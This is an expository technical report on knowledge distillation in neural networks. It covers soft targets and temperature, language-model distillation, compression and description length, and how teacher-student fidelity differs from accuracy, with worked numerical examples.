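# Knowledge distillation as compression of behaviour without explanation

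## What knowledge distillation is, and the claim about it

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the aim is usually to get nearly the same answers from a network that takes less memory and time to run. Engineers distil image classifiers, speech recognisers and language models. The standard method needs only the teacher's outputs, which makes it convenient but also prompts the complaint that distillation copies what the teacher does without explaining how the teacher does it.

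A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its architecture is the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the connections between units. Its weights are the numbers used in the arithmetic, often millions or billions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. After training, the weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs.

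In a classifier the last layer produces one raw score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits. A formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for answer $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary use. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps and so flattens the distribution.

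### One step of distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean point out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) that a good classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a chance many times larger than that of being a carrot. The ratio between the probabilities of two wrong answers carries information about how the network generalises, which an ordinary label ("BMW") leaves out. The teacher's probabilities for all the classes are called soft targets when they are used as a training signal.

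Suppose the teacher's logits for the photograph are 8, 4 and 0, and a half-trained student's are 8, 0 and 4. The student correctly identifies the car but ranks the two wrong answers in the opposite order from the teacher.

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.9817 | 0.0180 | 0.0003 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
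| Student's logits | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.9817 | 0.0003 | 0.0180 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

The student's loss has two parts, one for the true label and one for the teacher:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\,q^{(1)}\big) + \alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},\,q^{(T)}\big)$$

The cross-entropy $H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \ln b_i$ is small when $b$ gives high probability to the same classes as $a$. Here $y$ is the label (1 for BMW, 0 for the rest), $p$ is the teacher's probabilities, $q$ is the student's, and the superscript gives the temperature. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the teacher's probabilities.

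Many papers write the teacher's part with the KL divergence instead, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero when they are identical. The two versions differ only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so lowering one lowers the other. Papers also differ in which part $\alpha$ weights, so its values are not always directly comparable. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) applies it to the teacher's part, as above. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) applies it to the labels' part, so $\alpha = 0$ there means training on the teacher alone.

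In the example, the label part of the loss is 0.018 for both the student and the teacher, so it does not distinguish the two networks. It pushes the BMW logit up a little and the other two logits down, including the garbage-truck logit, which would have to rise to match the teacher's.

The teacher's part pushes each of the student's logits by $(p_i - q_i)/T$. At temperature 1, the push is 0.018 upwards for garbage truck, the same amount downwards for carrot, and zero for BMW. At temperature 4, the push for garbage truck is (0.245 − 0.090)/4, or 0.039, which the factor $T^2$ raises to 0.62, about 35 times the push at temperature 1. Without this factor, raising the temperature would shrink the pushes roughly as $1/T^2$ and so change the balance between label and teacher. An optimiser then alters all of the student's weights slightly to move the logits in the directions of the pushes, and goes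 on to the next batch of inputs. The teacher's weights never change. After training, the student runs at temperature 1 like any other network.

No single temperature is best. Hinton and colleagues show that at very high temperatures the method amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two networks' logits, provided each set averages zero. This gives very negative logits as much weight as the rest, although ordinary training hardly constrains them and they may be mostly noise. In their experiments with handwritten digits, students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, which suggests that a student too small to match all of the teacher's output does better when training ignores part of it.

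### Where the method came from

The early work was about ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil observed in *Model compression* (2006) that the best classifiers were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models, too large for a hearing aid or a handheld computer and too slow for a company with as much data as Google. They compressed such ensembles into smaller, faster models. Caruana and Jimmy Ba returned to the idea in 2014, using deep networks as teachers and shallow ones as students. Some of the shallow students became as accurate as deep networks, but they did not when trained directly on the original labels.

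The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) credits Hinton and colleagues with the term "knowledge distillation" and the use of temperature. In their digit experiment, a large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the labels without the usual protections against overfitting, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets at temperature 20. In their speech recognition experiment, a network trained on 3% of the data classified 44.5% of test frames (short slices of sound) correctly with ordinary labels. With soft targets from a teacher trained on all the data, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a network trained on everything.

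Their wording has also lasted. They credit the 2006 paper with showing that one small model can take over "the knowledge acquired by a large ensemble", a description that Stanton and colleagues treat as the conventional narrative of the whole field. The error counts support a narrower claim, that soft targets help a student give correct answers. A student might improve at the task for reasons that have little to do with learning this particular teacher's way of doing it. Mason-Williams and colleagues report that researchers still dispute why distilled students improve.

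### Distilling language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The program running the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each position is therefore a classification problem, so the loss above applies. Methods differ in whose text the student trains on and how much of the teacher's output is available for it to match.

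The most direct method takes a fixed body of text and trains the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position. A cruder method has the teacher generate the text and trains the student on it as if a person had written it. Kim and Rush (2016) developed this method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities over all possible translations of a sentence, but there are exponentially many, so they used only the best one that a search procedure could find with the teacher. For German and English, that single translation had on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability, but their best student still lost little quality and ran ten times faster than its teacher. Since the student is trained only on text, people without access to the teacher's probabilities can also use this method.

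Both methods train the student only to continue text it didn't write. In use it continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike any it was trained on. To address this, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, have the student write text and the teacher supply its probabilities at each position in that text. They tested this with a teacher of about 3 billion weights and students of 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, students improved on their starting performance 2.1 times as much as with older distillation methods on summarisation, and 1.7 times as much on translation.

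*Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a system for training language models, describes a form of the same idea that needs less computation. It compares the two networks only on the token the student chose, by subtracting the teacher's log-probability from the student's. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the difference is ln 10, about 2.3, and the update makes that token less likely next time.

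In all of these methods, the teacher contributes only probabilities or text, and the loss has no term for its layers, weights or intermediate results. Some variants depart from the standard method by adding a term for matching internal activity, and Mason-Williams and colleagues test a few of them.

### The claim, and three questions inside it

This report examines the claim that distillation compresses what a teacher does without explaining how it does it. Stanton and colleagues list several proposals to use distillation to transfer what a large opaque model has discovered into a simpler model that people can interpret, for instance in medical diagnosis. By contrast, Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, hold that image classifiers remain beyond human understanding even after such compression.

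It is hard to settle the matter in this form, because the claim bundles together three questions that call for different evidence.

- Do the student's outputs match the teacher's? Anyone who can run both networks on the same inputs can check.
- Does the student compute its outputs in the same way? To find out, researchers have to open both networks and test which internal parts do the work.
- Is the student easier to understand than the teacher? That depends partly on people, and on what they can explain or predict after studying it.

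A copy can match the original's behaviour perfectly and be perfectly clear without revealing how the original works. For example, two short programs can both add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one by looping through them and keeping a running total, the other by computing n(n+1)/2. They give the same answer for every n, but their steps have almost nothing in common. The formula is easy to understand, yet nobody could learn from it that the other program contains a loop.

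A student with the teacher's architecture could happen to learn exactly the teacher's weights. It would then give the same output as the teacher on every input and compute it in the same way, and it would be just as hard to understand. At the other extreme, the rule "anything with wheels is a BMW" is very easy to understand, but it matches a good classifier's outputs poorly and shares none of its workings.

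In the remaining case, two networks share computation but their outputs do not match. Identical weights would give identical outputs, but "the same way" here refers to steps and components, and two networks could share most of these yet differ in one number that decides many answers. An experiment by Hinton and colleagues suggests how this might look. They distilled a digit classifier without showing the student any 3s. On the test set the student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, mostly because the bias for the class "3", a constant that the network adds to that class's logit, was much too low. Raising the bias by 3.5 reduced the errors to 109, with only 14 on threes. The student had evidently learned most of what it needed to recognise a 3, even though this did not show in its original answers. Hinton and colleagues did not examine whether it recognised threes by the same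 steps as the teacher, so the experiment only illustrates a possibility.

Whether a student model matches its teacher's outputs is easy to confuse with whether it gives correct answers. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that distilled language models that did well on reasoning tasks did not always reproduce the teacher's written reasoning. Written reasoning is part of a model's output, like the final answer, so this difference doesn't show how the students compute.

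## What is compressed: the function, not the weights

One way to make a trained network smaller is to change its parameters, the stored numbers that consist mostly of weights. Pruning deletes the weights, units or layers that seem to matter least, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. According to *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), the best quantisation methods reduce language models from the 16 or 32 bits per weight used in training to 4 or fewer, with a small loss in performance. The result is a reduced form of the original network, in which a rounded weight keeps its position and nearly the same value.

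The other way is to work on the function, and this is what distillation does. Any network with nearly the same outputs will do. More exactly, a student $g$ compresses a teacher $f$ if $g$ takes fewer bits to store and

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[d(f(x),\,g(x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $D$ is the range of inputs, $d$ measures the difference between two outputs (by KL divergence, for instance), and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable average difference. All three are choices, and a student that passes under one set of choices may fail under another. The function doesn't determine the teacher's weights, because swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same.

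Qiu and colleagues see no fundamental distinction between quantisation and distillation, since both trade some predictive performance for a shorter description. That is fair if the aim is to count bits. The distinction matters more when asking whether the small network computes in the same way as the large one, because a quantised network keeps the large network's layers and units, while a student trained from random weights gets only the teacher's outputs.

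### Students cut from their teachers

Many recent students mix the two approaches. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and made two "Minitron" students with 4.5 billion each. For the "width" student, they kept all 32 layers but narrowed them by removing the units that were least active on 1,024 samples of text. For the "depth" student, they removed the 16 consecutive layers whose removal least harmed performance on a test of common-sense reasoning. They then trained both students only to match the teacher's probabilities, using 94 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the original model.

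The researchers did not have Llama's training data, so they first trained the teacher, Llama, further on about 100 billion tokens of their own. The students therefore copied a slightly altered Llama, but the published comparison is with the original.

In one set of tests, a student pruned from its teacher was a much better starting point than one with random weights. The pruned student begins with a subset of the teacher's weights, but distillation changes them in whatever way brings the two models' outputs closer, and nothing in the loss keeps them near their starting values. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), which describes a family of Korean and English models, raises the opposite concern, that a student pruned directly from its teacher may rely too much on the old architecture and generalise less well. The developers therefore used an intermediate model about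 half the teacher's size.

### Sizes and retained scores

Early distilled language models were only moderately smaller than their teachers. DistilGPT2, from 2019, has 82 million parameters in 6 layers, while its teacher, GPT-2, has 124 million in 12 layers (Haskins and Adams, 2025, *Distilled Circuits*). DistilBERT, distilled from the language model BERT, belongs to the same generation.

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes three students made from a parent with 24 billion parameters. The developers pruned the parent to 14 billion parameters and trained the pruned model by distillation, then repeated the process on each result to reach 8 billion and 3 billion. The parent was the teacher throughout. The developers write that the students keep "a large fraction of the teacher's capability", and support this with benchmark scores.

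A benchmark score measures how often a model answers correctly, not how often the student's answers match the teacher's. If the teacher answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly and the student a share $b$, their answers must differ on at least $|a-b|$ of the questions. They may differ on as many as $(1-a)+(1-b)$, or on all of them if that sum exceeds 1, because they may get different questions wrong. The last column of the table gives this range for the scores the developers reported. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, GSM8K of school mathematics problems, TriviaQA of general-knowledge questions and MATH of competition problems.

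| Student | Test | Teacher's score (%) | Student's score (%) | Answers that may differ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron width, 4.5B from 8B | MMLU | 65.3 | 60.5 | 4.8 to 74.2 |
| | GSM8K | 48.6 | 41.2 | 7.4 to 100 |
| Minitron depth, 4.5B from 8B | MMLU | 65.3 | 58.7 | 6.6 to 76.0 |
| | GSM8K | 48.6 | 16.8 | 31.8 to 100 |
| Ministral 3, 14B from 24B | MMLU | 81.0 | 79.4 | 1.6 to 39.6 |
| | TriviaQA | 79.3 | 74.9 | 4.4 to 45.8 |
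| | MATH | 55.8 | 67.6 | 11.8 to 76.6 |
| Ministral 3, 3B from 24B | MMLU | 81.0 | 70.7 | 10.3 to 48.3 |
| | TriviaQA | 79.3 | 59.2 | 20.1 to 61.5 |
| | MATH | 55.8 | 60.1 | 4.3 to 84.1 |

Some questions are hard for both networks, so the real figures are probably well below the maximum, but finding them would require comparing the networks' answers question by question. On MATH, all three Ministral students beat their teacher. To do so, the largest must have answered at least 11.8% of the problems differently from the teacher, so its higher accuracy makes it a less faithful copy.

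Wang (2026) points out in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that two models can have nearly equal scores and still differ in how confident they are, when they decline to answer, or how they handle rare cases. Mason-Williams and colleagues likewise note that distillation appears to be compression when judged by the student's accuracy and loss, and they compare outputs instead.

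Scores also depend on training after distillation. Sreenivas and colleagues trained the depth student further on mathematics, code and instructions, which raised its GSM8K score from 16.8% to 71.1%, compared with 83.8% for the instruction-tuned Llama. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) independently tested the student after different further training and reported 23.9%, about half the original model's score. On a set of programming problems, the student reached only 34.3% of the original's score. The paper cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. Even so, scores that vary this much for one distilled network are hard to treat as a measure of how much it took from its teacher.

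### What a student proves about description length

A student is proof that its teacher's behaviour on a given set of inputs has a description no longer than the student plus a list of corrections.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, explain the idea with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. In a two-part code, she first sends the parameters $\theta$ of a model and then whatever Bob still needs to recover the answers from that model's predictions:

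$$L = L(\theta) - \sum_i \log_2 q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to send the parameters, and $q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer $y_i$ for input $x_i$. An answer given probability 1/2 adds one bit to the total, and an answer given a very low probability adds many. Blier and Ollivier use a dataset's labels as the answers. Alice could just as well send a teacher's answers and use a student as her model.

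Take a hypothetical student with 82 million weights, the size of DistilGPT2, and a teacher with 124 million that sorts inputs into 100 classes. At 16 bits per weight, the student costs about 1.3 billion bits. Suppose it gives the teacher's top answer on 86% of 10,000 inputs. A simple way to pay for its errors is to list which 1,400 inputs are exceptions and name the teacher's class for each, out of the 99 that remain:

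$$\log_2\binom{10000}{1400} + 1400\,\log_2 99 \approx 5{,}840 + 9{,}280 \approx 15{,}100 \text{ bits}$$

The corrections take far fewer bits than the weights. But Alice could send all 10,000 answers as a plain list in 10,000 × log₂ 100, or about 66,400 bits. For so few inputs, sending the student takes about 20,000 times as many bits as sending the list.

Alice sends the weights only once, but the list and the corrections grow with the number of inputs, by about 6.6 and 1.5 bits per input respectively. If agreement stayed at 86%, the student would become shorter than the list at around 256 million inputs. At around 445 million, the corrections would take up the 672 million bits saved by using the smaller student. Beyond that, Alice's message would be shorter if she sent the teacher's weights, which need no corrections. A copy that makes errors at a steady rate therefore cannot be the shortest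 description of its teacher over an unlimited range of inputs. These figures cover only the top answer, and reproducing the teacher's full probabilities would take more bits.

The result is an upper bound, because a shorter description may exist. Counting stored weights usually gives a very loose bound. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that two-part codes are generally not the shortest available, and that their length depends on how finely one rounds the parameters. Blier and Ollivier calculated that simply listing the 60,000 labels of a standard set of handwritten digits takes 199,000 bits, while the weights of a good classifier take more than 400,000, even after pruning and quantisation.

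They then used a prequential code, in which Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks. Alice sends a first batch of labels, both train on it in exactly the same way, and the improved network lets her send the next batch in fewer bits. The total came to 4,100 bits, and Bob also ended up with the trained network, although Alice sent no weights.

Qiu and colleagues adapt this idea to distillation. Their method has four steps, which repeat until training ends:

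1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text, using random numbers that the sender and receiver share.
2. The sender, who also has the teacher, picks one by a rule that makes the chosen batch look like a random sample from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits only its number, which takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student on a batch.
4. The receiver regenerates that batch, and both train their copies of the student on it.

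The description is short because the sender uses bits only where the teacher and student disagree. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the description took about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, the hypothetical student would take 82 million bits instead of 1.3 billion, though Qiu and colleagues measured different models. They calculated the lengths without sending models, since the search for a batch can take impractically long. The code reproduces the student exactly but not the teacher, so recovering the teacher's exact answers takes extra bits for corrections.

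They found that, among models that reached the same loss, those with more parameters had shorter codes. A student with fewer weights than its teacher needs less memory and compute, but its weight count is a poor guide to how much information it contains.

### How small a student can be

No general method can find the smallest student for a given teacher. Mathematicians have proved that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description, for every case. Researchers can still measure how performance changes as students shrink, or estimate how much a network of a given size can store.

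Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, took the first approach, with language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They trained the students on the teacher's probabilities alone and fitted a formula for the student's loss:

$$L_S = L_T + g\cdot\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses on real text, $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor $g$ depends on the teacher's loss and on how well the same student would have done without a teacher. The other letters are fitted constants, and the formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%. More training shrinks the second term in the bracket towards zero, but only a larger student reduces the first. In the formula, the student's loss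 rises steadily as its size falls, with no minimum size below which distillation suddenly fails.

These losses measure how well a model predicts text, so they don't measure how closely the student matches the teacher either. Busbridge and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between teacher and student, and in every case it grew as the teacher got better. Beyond a certain point, a better teacher produced a student that was worse at predicting text, which researchers call the capacity gap. The Ministral developers also found that a stronger teacher did not produce a stronger student at this stage of training. Busbridge and colleagues found that, with enough data, ordinary training on text does at least as well as distillation, so distillation doesn't raise the best performance a small network can reach.

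The second approach gives a lower limit, but only for material that a network has to memorise. If a network can store $c$ bits per parameter, then $F$ bits of such material need at least $F/c$ parameters. Estimates of $c$ vary:

- Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random tokens, where there is no pattern to learn, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.
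- *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found 2 bits per parameter for facts such as the capital of a country, even with weights stored in 8 bits.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 for random labels.

By these estimates, a network with 82 million parameters could hold between 64 and 295 million bits, far less than the 1.3 billion bits its weights occupy. If a teacher with 124 million parameters were storing as much as it could, an 82-million-parameter student with the same capacity per parameter would lose at least a third of what the teacher stored. But Qiu and colleagues point out that modern models usually finish training well below their capacity, so the limit may not apply to a particular teacher and student.

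Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that the facts a model must store limit how small it can be. Better training can fit a skill such as arithmetic into fewer parameters, but the year a student contest began can't be worked out from general principles, so the model has to store it. Li put 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity to 93 models of known size and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. In a comparison of 100 models by release date, newer models did not score measurably higher on factual questions than older ones of the same size. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company, and it covers language models in general, not distilled ones in particular.

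The Ministral scores partly fit the argument. The TriviaQA score fell by 20 points from the 24-billion-parameter teacher to the 3-billion-parameter student, while no student scored below the teacher on MATH. However, the score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, fell from 51.3 to 23.3, even though the developers had copied the teacher's image encoder unchanged into every student. Forgotten facts alone are unlikely to explain so large a drop.

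## Matching the teacher and being right are different things

Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. Generalisation is how well a model predicts the true answers on inputs it did not see in training. Researchers measure both by running the student on new inputs, then comparing its outputs with the teacher's for fidelity and with the true labels for generalisation. If the teacher gets any of these inputs wrong, no student can score perfectly on both measures.

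*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes the same conflict in computer security, where an attacker queries someone else's model and trains a copy on the replies. To be faithful, the copy has to repeat the original's errors, even though avoiding them would make it more accurate.

A student can therefore beat its teacher only by failing to match it, as the Ministral students did on MATH. Stanton and colleagues make this point about self-distillation, in which the student has the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle match it exactly. They found that even some of these students were more accurate than their teachers.

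Higher fidelity usually improves the student's accuracy when the teacher is far more accurate than the student could become alone, because most of their disagreements are then the student's mistakes. Stanton and colleagues saw this when the teacher was an ensemble.

### Two measures of fidelity

Stanton and colleagues score fidelity over $n$ test inputs in two ways:

$$\text{top-1 agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big\{\arg\max_j p_{ij} = \arg\max_j q_{ij}\Big\}$$

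$$\text{mean KL divergence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability the teacher gives to answer $j$ on input $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is the student's. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the teacher's and student's most probable answers are the same and 0 if not. The first measure uses only these top answers, while the second uses all the probabilities and is in nats because the logarithm is natural.

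The two measures can rank students in opposite orders, even on a single input:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Same top answer as teacher? | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | |
| Confident student | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes | 0.69 |
| Undecided student | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | no | 0.005 |

The teacher only slightly prefers answer A to answer B. The confident student also chooses A, but with much more certainty. Its divergence from the teacher comes from B, where the teacher's probability is nine times the student's. The undecided student matches the teacher's probabilities almost exactly but ranks B slightly above A, so its top answer differs from the teacher's.

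A student with a very small divergence can miss the teacher's top answer only near such a tie. A network's lead is the gap between the probabilities of its first and second answers. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove that two classifiers can choose different answers only if their probabilities differ, in total, by more than the smaller of their two leads. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the total difference is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is about 0.10 for the undecided student. If both networks had leads larger than that, they would have to agree. However, two networks can share a top answer and still be arbitrarily far apart in KL divergence.

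KL divergence also depends on which network comes first. For the confident student, swapping teacher and student changes it from 0.69 to 0.42. Some researchers prefer the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each network's output distribution with the average of the two, so the order doesn't matter and the value never exceeds ln 2. Mason-Williams and colleagues use it alongside top-1 agreement and two other measures.

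None of these measures requires access to a network's weights. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) therefore uses output-based measures to compare language models, including those that companies offer only through an online interface.

### How accuracy limits agreement

Two networks can agree often without either having copied the other, simply because both are good at the task. The table of Minitron and Ministral scores gave the range of answers that may differ between two networks with known accuracies. Subtracting both ends of that range from 1 gives the limits on agreement between a teacher with accuracy $a$ and a student with accuracy $b$:

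$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;\text{top-1 agreement}\;\le\;1-|a-b|$$

Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary models that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of a test set. The 55% model agrees with the 95% model on between 50% and 60% of the inputs, and the 75% model on between 70% and 80%. The 75% model will therefore always look like the better copy of the 95% model, even though all three were trained independently.

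One remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, do this for a simplified kind of agreement, in which two systems match on an input if both are right or both are wrong. If errors fell independently, the expected share of matches would be

$$c_{\text{exp}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

For the 75% and 95% models this is 72.5%. They then compute

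$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share. A value of 0 means no more matches than chance, and 1 means a match on every input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes several other corrections. One of them places the observed disagreement on a scale from the smallest to the largest value that the two accuracies permit.

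These corrections underestimate how often unrelated networks agree, because the networks' errors aren't independent. Some images are blurred, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and most networks get them wrong. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same image classifier ten times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, changing the random starting weights and the order of the data each time. The networks were right on 73.3% of test images and agreed with each other on 73.2%. A second network gave the same answer as the first 88.6% of the time when the first was right and 31.2% of the time when it was wrong, although each image had 99 possible wrong answers.

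These figures give a $\kappa$ of about 0.57, by Geirhos and colleagues' formula, for networks that never saw each other's outputs. $\kappa$ can be high even when the networks are built differently. The highest value among the image classifiers that Geirhos and colleagues compared was 0.79, between one with 121 layers and one with 18. A $\kappa$ well above zero is therefore normal for two networks trained on the same data, and the formula can't distinguish this from copying.

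### Control students

To measure how much agreement arises without copying, researchers also train control networks that have no access to the teacher, then compare their outputs with the teacher's. If the student agrees with the teacher more than the controls do, distillation from that teacher can explain the difference.

As a control, Stanton and colleagues train a second teacher independently, distil a student from it by the same procedure, and compare that student with the first teacher. If the control student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from general competence. In their image experiments, the two rates of agreement were often close.

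This test is strict because it counts only the behaviour peculiar to one teacher. Any two good teachers will rate a BMW as more like a garbage truck than a carrot, so the students of both learn to do the same, and the comparison cancels it out. This is the right way to check whether the student is a copy of this teacher, but it underestimates how much the student learned from its teacher.

Mason-Williams and colleagues use two other controls. In one, they train a network on the ordinary labels, starting from the teacher's initial weights, as their distilled students do, but with the data in a different order. This control shows how much similarity to the teacher comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the labels. In an experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues with CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with 10 classes, two networks disagreed on 8.0% of test images when both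 their starting weights and data order differed, and on 5.7% when they had the same starting weights. Fixing only the data order made almost no difference. A control with fresh starting weights might therefore resemble the teacher less than the students do for a reason unrelated to distillation.

The other control keeps the distillation loss but replaces the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, so every class has the same probability. With three classes and a weight of $\alpha = 0.1$ on this part of the loss, the combined target for the photograph of the BMW is 0.933 for BMW and 0.033 each for garbage truck and carrot. The student still gets softened targets, but they contain no information from any teacher. If its accuracy improves as much as a distilled student's, the improvement did not require the teacher's knowledge.

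The uniform control is less useful for judging fidelity when $\alpha$ is large. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the combined target is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the control's probabilities are far from those of any confident teacher, and a distilled student easily scores better than it on KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence. Mason-Williams and colleagues partly guard against this by counting knowledge as transferred only if the distilled students are closer to the teacher than both controls on most of their measures. They train ten students per setting and test whether the difference is statistically significant. With that many runs, even a tiny difference can be significant, and they call such cases marginal.

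### Agreement on the teacher's errors

Agreement on the teacher's errors is much better evidence that a student has copied the teacher than agreement on its correct answers. A student could learn the correct answers from the labels alone, whereas good training on the labels would lead it away from the teacher's errors.

It needs a control as well, as the 31.2% of shared mistakes on CIFAR-100 makes clear. Mason-Williams and colleagues split the test inputs into those the teacher got right and those it got wrong, and subtract the control's agreement in each group:

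$$\Delta_{\text{right}} = A_{\text{right}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{right}}(\text{control})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{wrong}} = A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{control})$$

Each $A$ is the model's top-1 agreement with the teacher within that group. If $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ is larger than $\Delta_{\text{right}}$, the paper calls this "negative asymmetric transfer". It finds this in most settings where the student had clearly copied something, and concludes that distillation favours the teacher's mistakes.

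Negative asymmetric transfer alone doesn't show that distillation passes on errors more readily than correct answers, because agreement has much more room to rise on errors. The independent CIFAR-100 networks, which serve as the control, already agree with the teacher on 88.6% of the inputs it gets right and 31.2% of those it gets wrong. A perfect copy would agree on 100% of both, a gain of 11.4 points on the right answers and 68.8 points on the errors, so even a perfect copy would meet the definition of negative asymmetric transfer. A large $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ is still good evidence that the student copied its teacher, and it is a concern if the teacher's errors are harmful.

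"The same error" can mean the same wrong answer or just a wrong answer to the same question. The $\kappa$ of Geirhos and colleagues uses the looser meaning. On CIFAR-100, two independent networks were both wrong on about 18% of the test images but gave the same wrong answer on only about 8%. The stricter count is more informative for a student meant to copy a particular teacher. Geirhos and colleagues were instead comparing the strategies of people and machines, and they consider shared errors necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

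### Fidelity on which inputs?

Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity relative to a chosen distribution of inputs. In one experiment, they used a classifier of clothing pictures to label a dataset, then trained ten copies on those labels with different starting weights and data orders. The copies agreed with each other 93.4% of the time on ordinary test images, 67.1% on images altered slightly to cause mistakes, and 60.2% on random pixels. When two copies disagree, at least one of them fails to match the original, so a fidelity figure means little without a description of the test inputs.

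Fixing every controllable source of randomness, which left only small variations in the hardware's arithmetic, raised agreement on the test images to just 93.7%. The original classifier was right about 90% of the time, so the copies were not poor by ordinary standards.

Fidelity can also differ between the inputs used for distillation and new inputs. In one experiment by Stanton and colleagues, a larger distillation set raised the student's agreement with the teacher on new images but lowered it on the training images.

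Sampling cannot prove that two networks agree on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding this is NP-hard in general, even with full access to both sets of weights, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They also describe a type of two-layer network, $3k$ units wide, whose output is zero on all but a fraction of at most $p^{-k}$ of its inputs, where $p$ is the number of values each input feature can take. For 8-bit pixels and a network only 30 units wide, that is less than one input in $10^{24}$. A copy that always gave zero would pass any feasible random test. Trained networks may be better behaved than these worst cases, which were built for a proof, but a test supports a claim of fidelity only over the range of inputs it samples.

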